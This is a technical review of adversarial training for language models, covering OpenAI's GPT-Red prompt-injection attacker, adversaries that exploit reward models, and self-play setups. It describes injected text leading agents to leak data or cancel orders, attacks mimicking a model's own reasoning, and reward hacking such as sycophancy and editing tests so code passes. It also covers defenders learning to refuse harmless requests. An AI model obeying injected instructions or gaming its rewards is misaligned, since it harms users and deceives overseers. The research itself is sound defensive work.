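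The attacker in GPT-Red can test and revise its attacks. It writes an attack to a file, sends it to the defender through a tool, sees how the defender responds and edits the file. It often also sees the probability the defender assigned to each word, and it can write code that tries many variants at once. In an experiment with an attacker that had no special training, refining one attack over several queries worked better than using the same number of queries on unrelated attempts.

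One iteration of the training has seven steps:

1. The program picks a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually a tool result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password or delete a folder.
3. The attacker experiments with the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An attack that breaks the rules earns 0.
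5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The program calculates the rewards, which depend on the task. The attacker's depends on whether it achieved its goal, and the defender's also on whether it finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rules in step 4 prevent the attacker from winning by editing parts of the task that no real attacker could reach. The attacker can change one tool result or a few ordinary files, such as a downloaded report, but not the user's instructions or the way a tool works.

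The tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, which includes web browsing, email, coding and the use of unfamiliar tools. Wallace and colleagues turn a task into an attack task by choosing a point where outside text enters it. OpenAI can therefore produce matching attack tasks with fairly little effort as it adds new abilities to its models.

They tested the value of a learning attacker in a smaller, controlled experiment. In each task, the defender had instructions from its developer, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message that tried to override them. They trained a small GPT-5 model as the defender against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The learning attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests, and did so fastest. The paper shows these results as curves, without numbers.

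Later versions of the attacker from self-play were also better than early ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just cycling through strategies. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained against.

### GPT-Red as an attacker

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 matched the human competitors when it had a single try, and did better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the people. However, the humans had worked under different conditions, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

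GPT-Red also attacked a coding assistant built on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios where the goal was to steal data. GPT-5.5, with the same tools but no attacker training, did about as well on the easy scenarios but got stuck on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to find attacks. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product to sell at a loss and cancel another customer's order.

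### The effect on GPT-5.6

According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on a set of attacks that GPT-Red had generated, along with other tasks. GPT-Red had learned through self-play, but GPT-5.6 learned from something closer to a very large and varied fixed collection of attacks. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2.

The most striking improvement was against attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, so that it mistakes planted text for its own earlier thoughts. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The attacks in the test were new, but they came from an attacker trained by the same kind of method as GPT-Red and were of a type that GPT-Red also produces. The two models also differ in much more than their training against GPT-Red, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain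 is due to GPT-Red.

Other tests were further from the training data. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's prompt injections and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, and all agentic coding tasks. On these tests, GPT-5.6's success rate rose during training to between just over 50% and 89%. Some of the remaining failures may be marking errors, since they say that noise in the labels and rewards can keep any model from reaching 100%. But these rates are clearly below 95.9%, and they probably better indicate how GPT-5.6 would perform against unfamiliar attacks.

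Wallace and colleagues also rebuilt the 2025 competition internally and had GPT-Red attack each model, letting it test its drafts. Averaged over attempts, its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. Even at 4% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time, although attempts are unlikely to be independent. The test also left out OpenAI's separate safeguards around its models, which would make a real attack harder. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for the original competition, although the automatic marking wrongly counted one as a success.

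All these figures come from the company that makes the model. Wallace and colleagues say they also measured whether GPT-5.6 refuses too much, but they give no figures. The smaller studies report a trade-off between robustness and excessive refusal, and AdvGame's results on Llama show how severe excessive refusal can be.

They also don't report training a new adversary against the finished GPT-5.6, as researchers did with KataGo. GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6's responses, but it had trained only against GPT-5.5 and older models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A new attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6 might therefore do much better than 4%. Training one on GPT-Red's scale would take as much compute as a major stage in building the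 model, which few outsiders could afford, but the Go adversaries needed only a small fraction of the compute used to train the programs they beat.

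## Adversaries that search for errors in the reward model

When an attacker and a defender train together, both learn from a judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. Ordinary training on a reward model has the same weakness. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, by minimising

loss = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

where R is the reward model's score for a response. They then train a language model, the policy, to write responses that score highly.

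### How a policy finds overrated responses

The preference data used to train a reward model covers only a small part of what a language model could write. Outside that part, the reward model's scores are less reliable, and some bad responses get high scores. If the policy happens to write such a response, training makes similar responses more likely, just as it would after a good one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls this reward gaming and lists a reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one possible source.

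Simply choosing the response with the highest score favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest score is then overrated by 1.8 on average. With 1,000 responses, it is overrated by 3.2 on average.

The usual accuracy tests can miss this problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models using the same preference data. At the largest model size, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, the others scored that response lower, especially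 those built from a different pretrained copy. Training a policy on one of the reward models made them disagree more.

Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. This can limit reward hacking, but as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and it also penalises changes that are real improvements.

### Giving the reward model an adversary

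In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues observed that a learning system searches for flaws in its reward function, while the reward function is static and can't respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, so that it could look for situations that the system rates highly but a person would rate poorly. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another learns to detect it.

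Reinforcement learning would need human ratings for a very large number of responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider this too expensive and use a second reward model instead of human raters. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model as the adversary, with an adversarial reward that depends on the scores of both reward models.

Write R₁ for the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ for the score from the other one, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary's reward for a response is

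R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T

R₁ − C otherwise

The threshold T is the average R₁ score of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. C is large enough that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. For example, with λ = 2 and T = 0, a response with R₁ = 1.2 and R₂ = −0.5 earns

1.2 − 2 × (−0.5) = 2.2

The weight λ keeps the adversary from writing responses that both models rate as good. Suppose another response has R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 1. It would earn 2 with λ = 1, more than the first response's 1.7, but only 1 with λ = 2. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the adversary earned most of its reward by lowering R₂, while the threshold kept R₁ high.

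The full method has five steps:

1. The adversary starts as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trains on ordinary prompts with the reward above.
2. A filter keeps a response only if R₁ exceeds T and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting model's responses. If those values followed a bell curve, about one ordinary response in 40 would pass the second test.
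3. The program pairs each remaining response with an ordinary one that has an above-average R₁ score. It labels the ordinary response as better, without asking a person.
4. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch.
5. The adversary then attacks the new reward model. After two rounds the attacks stopped working, and Bukharin and colleagues ended the training.

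More attack data made the final policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. The automatic labels can also be wrong. If R₁ scores an unusual but good response correctly and R₂ does not, Adv-RM will train the new reward model to underrate it.

### Attacks on small and large reward models

Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement to measure true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and then attacked one of them. An attack counted as a strict success if the attacked model scored the response above the average for ordinary responses, while the large model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below.

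On 128 test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time by this standard. An ordinary policy, trained on the target's score for three times as long as it took to get the best results, succeeded on 1.34% of the prompts. The ordinary policy's responses were often still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. The comparison somewhat favours Adv-RM because it wrote four responses per prompt and submitted the one with the highest R₁ − λR₂, but this can't explain such a large gap.

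The full method succeeded 93% of the time on the training prompts. Removing the filter reduced this rate to 73%, weighting the two reward models equally reduced it to 16%, and removing the threshold reduced it to 0%.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three of the best public reward models. Here an attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's response above an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged responses to 128 prompts.

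| Reward model under attack | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | An exploit the adversary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Leaving out punctuation |

The 24% stands out. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may also fool language-model judges. The judge and the reward model here both come from Meta's Llama family, so they may share some errors, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

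Policies could train longer on the repaired reward models before reward hacking appeared. Bukharin and colleagues report three times as long in their introduction and two to three times as long in their results. In the synthetic test, the policy's best score improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that the score fell later and by less. This helps developers who have no true measure of quality, because they may not notice when they should stop training. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

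### When disagreement marks a bad response

Adv-RM assumes that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this by measuring how disagreement correlated with the large model's quality scores. The correlation was −0.70 for the adversary's responses, so greater disagreement usually meant lower quality, but it was practically zero (−0.05) for ordinary responses.

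Strong disagreement is therefore a useful sign of an attack, while small disagreements are a poor indicator of quality. This is a reason to use disagreement to find training examples, as Adv-RM does, rather than subtract it from the reward throughout policy training. But the −0.70 comes from an adversary trained to find responses that R₂ rates poorly, so it doesn't measure how many bad responses both models rate highly.

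Adv-RM tends to miss those responses. If R₁ and R₂ both score a bad response at 1.2, the adversary's reward with λ = 2 is

1.2 − 2 × 1.2 = −1.2

Training therefore moves the adversary away from errors that the two models share, and any responses it still writes that exploit these errors are unlikely to pass the filter. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Such errors may be common. In the synthetic test, the two reward models came from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same responses. Combining the scores of five reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the models had different pretraining seeds, but even those models shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those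 trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why adding reward models has limited value. Suppose J of them score a response, and each score is the true quality plus a shared error c and an individual error u. If the errors are independent, then

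variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Averaging reward models reduces only their individual errors, u. The error they share, c, remains, and it doesn't affect how much they disagree. If Var(c) is 0.25 and Var(u) is 0.75, a single model has an error variance of 1. Averaging five models lowers this to 0.40 and averaging a hundred lowers it to about 0.26, but no number of models can lower it below 0.25.

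More search makes the remaining error worse. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a program picks the highest-scoring of K responses, the average overstatement from these errors is at most

√(2v ln K)

where v is the error variance, as long as large errors are no more common than a bell curve would allow. With 1,000 responses, this limit is 3.7 for one reward model, 2.4 for five and 1.9 for an unlimited number.

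They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify a shared error. If two reward models both give a response 1.2, its quality may be 1.2, or it may be −1 with both models overrating it by 2.2. Larger groups can have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that even when a policy was trained on several evaluators, its rewards eventually rose while its accuracy in mathematics fell.

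Detecting a shared error requires outside information about quality. Afrin and Shihab recommend two sources whose errors are independent, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate judge. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice.

### Auditing the reward model's internal representations

A reward model's activations contain more information than its single score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to detect exploits. Its method, ARA, freezes the reward model and trains two other networks. The Hacker is a language model that searches for exploits. The Auditor is a small classifier that takes the activations in the reward model's second-to-last layer as input and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good.

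The Hacker's reward is

R + 0.5 ln A

minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting model. If the Auditor gives a response a 90% chance of being genuine, the Hacker loses 0.05. At 10% it loses 1.15. So it does best with responses that get a high score without arousing the Auditor's suspicion.

The Auditor also needs examples of good responses and exploits. The good ones are preferred responses from the preference data, which Beigi and colleagues check against a separate measure for each task. They can't label everything the Hacker writes as an exploit, because some of it is good, so they calculate

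S = (1 − C)G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response scores 1.0, the rejected one 0.5 and the Hacker's 1.4, G is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. C compares two directions in the reward model's internal representation, the one from the rejected response to the Hacker's and the one from the rejected response to the preferred one. It is 1 if they are the same. If C is 0.25 in this example, S is 0.6, which marks a likely exploit. If C is 1, S is 0 no matter how high the Hacker's response scores.

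To keep either side from getting too far ahead, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is evading it. It also keeps training on up to 1,000 earlier exploits that are hard for it to detect. This set of exploits resembles the archives of past opponents in competitive evolution.

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

R × A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3, depending on the task. The Auditor's average A was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits with similarly high reward-model scores. With γ = 2, a response at the first average keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%.

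The experiments covered three forms of reward hacking. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length bias means writing more than the task needs. Code gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Code solved" is the share of problems whose first solution passed hidden tests. "Retrained reward model" used the Hacker's exploits as extra preference data, without an Auditor.

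| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Average length in tokens | Code gaming | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Several reward models, averaged | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
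| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA reduced all three problems the most and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits gave only part of the benefit, so the Auditor also contributed. Beigi and colleagues think Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models shared biases from their training data. That explanation fits the calculation above, but ARA also benefited from checking its good examples against separate measures, which Adv-RM does not do.

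The Hacker's learned behavior carried over between tasks. Training it only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it got no reward for sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Both baselines are the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the increase might come from further training in general. A policy trained on the same code problems without exploits would help separate these effects.

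The Auditor's skill transferred less evenly. Beigi and colleagues measured it by AUC, the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit. Guessing would give 0.5. When the Auditor was transferred between sycophancy and length bias, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77, close to its level on the original task. Transfer to or from code gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62. So an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit may miss a second kind, even when a policy that learns the first becomes more likely to use the second.

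The Auditor's accuracy on its own task is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84, but also error rates of 4% to 9% for both genuine responses and exploits. Error rates that low would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same examples, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests. The AUCs are probably the safer guide.

ARA uses one reward model, so it doesn't depend on a second one making different errors. But if the people who supplied the preference data favoured flattering answers, flattery can fall in the preferred direction. C is then close to 1, and the filter discards the example. Beigi and colleagues say that such failures, and flaws in the preference data itself, may need other remedies. In a test where the exploits lay in the preferred direction, the Auditor's average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it had learned more than this one direction.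 Checking the examples against separate measures should also help, if those measures don't have the same bias.

Freezing the Auditor also creates a risk that a policy may later learn to evade it. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to withstand ordinary policy training because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it. But KataGo had also trained against strong adversaries before new ones beat it. Training a new Hacker against the frozen Auditor would be a stricter test.

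### Training on damaged text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, create attack examples by editing responses. They delete or swap characters and words, use the model's gradients to choose replacement words, or insert unrelated sentences. None of these edits should make a response better, so they penalise the reward model by

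max(0, R(edited) − R(original))²

If the original scores 1.0 and the edited version scores 1.3, the penalty is 0.09. If the edited version scores 0.8, there is no penalty. The method also trains the model to resist small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the network.

Training against one attack often gave little protection against another, so they combined the training methods. To test the reward models, they edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps, trying 256 versions at each step. An attack succeeded if the edited response outscored the preferred one. Combined training reduced the success rate from 93.3% to 62.7% for simple edits and from 95.3% to 64.7% for gradient-guided ones. Replacements chosen by a language model to fit the sentence still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, but needed an average of 83 steps, up from 49. An inserted sentence succeeded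 if it raised the preferred response's score at all, and the success rate fell from 2.33% to 0.03%.

Tamber and colleagues ran these attacks on reward models built from Llama 3.2 3B. They then gave the same combined training to reward models built from the larger Llama 3.1 8B, and used those to train policies that also started from Llama 3.1 8B. They used Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash to compare the resulting policies with policies from the ordinary reward model on 1,774 prompts. With medium-strength adversarial training of the reward model and a weak penalty on drift, the new policy won 46.3% of comparisons, the policy from the ordinary reward model won 42.6%, and 11.1% were ties. With a stronger penalty on drift, the figures were 46.1%, 39.9% and 14.0%. These differences are statistically significant but small. The new policies also stayed closer to the starting model, which is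 consistent with less reward hacking.

This method can correct an error even if every reward model shares it, because the label comes from how the program made the text, not from another model's score. However, it covers only errors that such edits expose, which leaves out flattering answers and confident false claims because they aren't damaged versions of something better. The Gemini comparison might also miss errors if the judge shares them with the reward model.

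### When the program can check the answer

In mathematics, an answer key can supply the outside information that other methods lack. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses one to train a reward model, called the verifier, on school-level problems. A larger language model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while the sneaky prover, which is the adversary, tries to get incorrect ones accepted.

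Each round starts by training a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier. For each role, the program subtracts the average verifier score for the problem from each solution's score. If a sneaky solution scores 0.6 above average, its reward is 0.6 if it is wrong and −0.6 if it is right. A helpful solution with the same score gets 0.6 if it is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. Any solution that scores below average gets −1.

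Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized whether a solution was correct or incorrect, as its role required, over whether it persuaded the verifier. This worked less well, perhaps because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier could distinguish them without checking the mathematics.

Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised game where the prover can use any fixed rule for writing solutions. They prove that in an equilibrium with the verifier moving first, the helpful prover is always right, the verifier accepts its solutions, and no sneaky prover can get a wrong solution accepted. Real language models don't meet the assumptions, so the researchers tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them.

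These attackers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attacker fooled one from after the initial round within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. But a verifier with as much compute as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover so similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

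The game also made solutions easier for people to check. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible. With the game, contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. They got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed. The helpful prover solved more problems than before training but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax.

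The answer key here can still expose an error that two verifiers share, because it marks a wrong solution as wrong even when both give it a high score. But the key checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct, and every verifier learns to accept it. Kirchner and colleagues hope that what the models learn on checkable problems carries over to tasks without an answer key, but they did not test this.

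## How adversarial training is gamed, collapses or hides faults

Adversarial training can fail while its own scores keep improving. The attacker may win only because the judge makes mistakes, or training may collapse because two models teach each other wrong answers. Training may also leave a fault in place and make it harder to find. Even when training works, it produces a model that is very good at attacking other models and could be misused. Researchers have seen mistaken verdicts and collapse in ordinary training runs. The main evidence for hidden faults comes from models that researchers deliberately built with faults, and misuse is so far a prediction.

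### Attacks that win on a technicality

An attacker earns its reward when the judge records a failure, whether or not the defender did anything wrong. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its responses. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. Any such reply fails the check, although the person who wrote the rule probably didn't mean it to cover Chinese writing. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. One attacker came to specialise in short prompts with odd formatting, special characters or several languages.

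The defender's reward is then wrong too. The defender loses reward for answering in Chinese, so it may learn to refuse harmless requests in Chinese whenever its instructions mention symbols.

Other cases are harder to classify. In one task, the defender had to name the first car brand in "the attacker's message". The attacker wrote a message that contained Audi and then BMW, but labelled only the part with BMW as the attacker's message. The defender chose BMW, which counted as a failure. This was arguably a sensible reading of the message, but it arguably also let an outsider redefine a term in the developer's instructions, which the defender is supposed to resist. Wherever the judge draws the line, the attacker gains by finding cases close to it.

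A judge's mistakes matter more as the defender improves. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. If half of 1,000 attacks work, the judge records 500 real successes and 5 false ones. If only 1% work, it records 10 real successes and about 10 false ones. About half of the attacker's reward then comes from the judge's errors, even if the attacker found them by chance, and training will push it to find more.

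This problem shows up as recorded successes that a person reading the exchange would not count. The only recorded success of a human-written attack against GPT-5.6 was such a case. A training run produces far too many successes for people to read each one, as they could with that single case.

OpenAI's main remedy is to reject invalid attacks automatically and give them a reward of 0. Programs and language models check, for example, that planted text matches the tool's normal output format or isn't too long. Jailbreak tasks needed two more filters, one for attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation and one for attacks that supply the harmful content themselves. The second is needed because the judge scores how close the defender's response comes to the most harmful answer possible. An attacker could therefore earn a high reward by pasting forbidden instructions into its own message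 and asking for a translation, even though the user would learn nothing new.

These filters examine the attack, so they can't catch a mistake in the rule or in the judge. A request to reply in Chinese would pass them because it is short, well formed and plausible. The remedy in that case is to rewrite the rule or drop the task. A judge may also lack the knowledge it needs. In one published attack, the attacker sought instructions for making a nerve agent by asking for help with a novel about a perfume of the same name. A response could contain the quantities and steps of a harmful answer and still be useless for making the weapon, and a judge would need to know some chemistry to tell.

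The plausibility filter also has a drawback, since real attackers can use implausible attacks. AdvGame's defender, which trained only on readable attacks, remained fairly vulnerable to unreadable ones.

Wallace and colleagues call their validity checks highly effective, but they base this on their own qualitative assessment. An error rate would be better evidence, and they could estimate one by having people mark a random sample of the attacker's successes again.

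### Models that set problems for each other

In proposer-solver training, one language model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, answers them. Often the same model plays both roles. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for problems the solver gets wrong. Developers hope this will let models keep improving without human-written problems.

The proposer is an adversary that chooses training tasks, and like the maze designers, it gains from choosing impossible ones. It can also set a problem with no definite answer, or supply a wrong answer with it. The solver then learns from a reward that depends little on whether its answers are correct.

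In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better reward or a filter on the problems does more to prevent this. They used one small model, Qwen3-4B, as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver had to predict the output. The filter ran each program twice and kept it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

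They also varied both rewards. The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with itself. In the second case it answered each problem 16 times, and an answer that appeared 12 times earned 12/16, or 0.75, whether or not it was right. The proposer's reward was always

1 − (the solver's success rate)

but "success" meant matching either the true output or the output that the proposer had claimed.

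Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The table gives the solver's accuracy on test problems. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
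| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, training worked under every reward tested, even when neither role's reward used the true output. This is presumably because the model's most common answer is often right when a program has a clear output. With the filter off, no reward prevented collapse in Python.

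The collapse had two causes. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the most reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Once all 16 answers match, each gets a reward of 1. The training method, GRPO, learns only from differences in reward within a group, so it then has no signal for correcting wrong answers. A solver rewarded for the true output failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how the computer displays decimals or on side effects, so the "true" output was no longer a useful training signal.

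The small language rules out such programs, and the solvers trained in it that were rewarded for the true output did not collapse without the filter. The finding that no reward works without a filter therefore applies to the Python task, not to every kind of problem. The solvers that avoided collapse didn't clearly improve either, but each run had only 150 test questions, so a difference of a few points from the filtered runs could be chance.

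In Python, with no filter and the solver rewarded for agreement, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer was better informed, with a reward based on the true output rather than the claimed one. Both runs ended near zero. Pu and colleagues call this faster collapse the Grounded Proposer Paradox and explain that an informed proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. The effect may not be general, because in the small language the solver with the informed proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 38% against 18%.

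They then let some bad programs through, using the agreement reward for the solver and the claimed output for the proposer. When each bad program had a 5% chance of passing the filter, the gap between the solver's agreement score and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on test problems hardly changed, at 66.8% compared with 67.4%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% chance, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. At that point, the solver scored 32.9% on a broader test that included other kinds of problem, slightly above its 31.3% before training, so a developer who watched only the broad average would have missed the collapse. The gap between agreement and accuracy gave an early warning, since it had already widened at a 5% chance.

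Oddly, the 5% leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start of training, but much more when it was introduced after 150 steps with the strict filter. In the second case, accuracy on test problems was 48.1% at step 500, compared with 68.6% when the strict filter stayed in place. Single runs may vary a lot, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

The filter prevents collapse but doesn't keep the solver learning. With the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool late in training, mainly because the rest no longer matched the solver's level. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

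### Checking answers without a program

For many questions, no program can compute the answer. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. A proposer starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. A solver then has to find the answer by searching. If the proposer were rewarded just for stumping the solver, it could write a question whose correct answer is not the name it started from.

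Lu and colleagues therefore test each question first by giving it to the solver with all the documents that the proposer found but no search tool. If the solver doesn't produce the expected answer, they discard the question. They also use simpler rules to remove questions that are very short, contain the answer or come from a proposer that never searched.

The proposer can game this check too. Suppose its searches returned five biographies. It could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy to answer from those five pages and impossible to answer from the whole collection. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues mix in unrelated documents from other searches. The proposer isn't told which ones, so its question has to identify the answer even when other people's biographies are present.

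The check was tested on Qwen2.5-7B. The first column covers three sets of general questions, and the second covers four sets that need several steps of reasoning.

| Training | General questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Self-play, no answer check | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Check, no unrelated documents | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Check, one unrelated document | 58.5% | 36.9% |
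| Check, four unrelated documents | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| Check, seven unrelated documents | 57.8% | 35.9% |

Without the check, self-play taught the model almost nothing, though it did not collapse. The best number of unrelated documents is less certain, since the multi-step scores go down, up and down again as the number rises. Too many documents probably confuse the solver and lead it to reject good questions. The check also depends on the model being trained, so it will reject a good question that the model can't answer even when given the documents.

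### Problems that are valid but useless

A problem may not be worth solving even if its answer can be checked perfectly. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model, the solver, to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The goal was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote a simpler related one for practice. The proposer received no reward if the solver never succeeded or if the practice problem was among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, it received a larger reward for harder problems.

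Lean ensured that no false proof earned a reward, but the proposer's problems still grew longer and more convoluted. By late in training, over 80% of them required the solver to prove a statement of the form "A or B". Joining statements with "or" is an easy way to make a problem awkward, but practising on such problems did little to help the solver with those it was meant to learn to solve.

To remedy this, Bailey and colleagues add a third model, the Guide, which scores each practice problem for how closely it relates to the unsolved problem and how clearly it is written. They multiply this score by the difficulty reward, so a hard but irrelevant problem gets a low reward. The Guide starts as a copy of the same model and doesn't learn during self-play. With the Guide, the share of "or" problems stayed close to the share in the original set. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model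 had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could solve in four attempts at each. They estimate from fitted curves that, with unlimited training, their method would solve 7% more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The proposer could learn to fool a fixed Guide, as it could any fixed judge, and the Guide's scores alone wouldn't reveal this because they would stay high. The continued rise in solved problems is better evidence that the Guide worked. But Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after reading the problems from a long trial run and noting their flaws, so it guards mainly against flaws that people had already seen.

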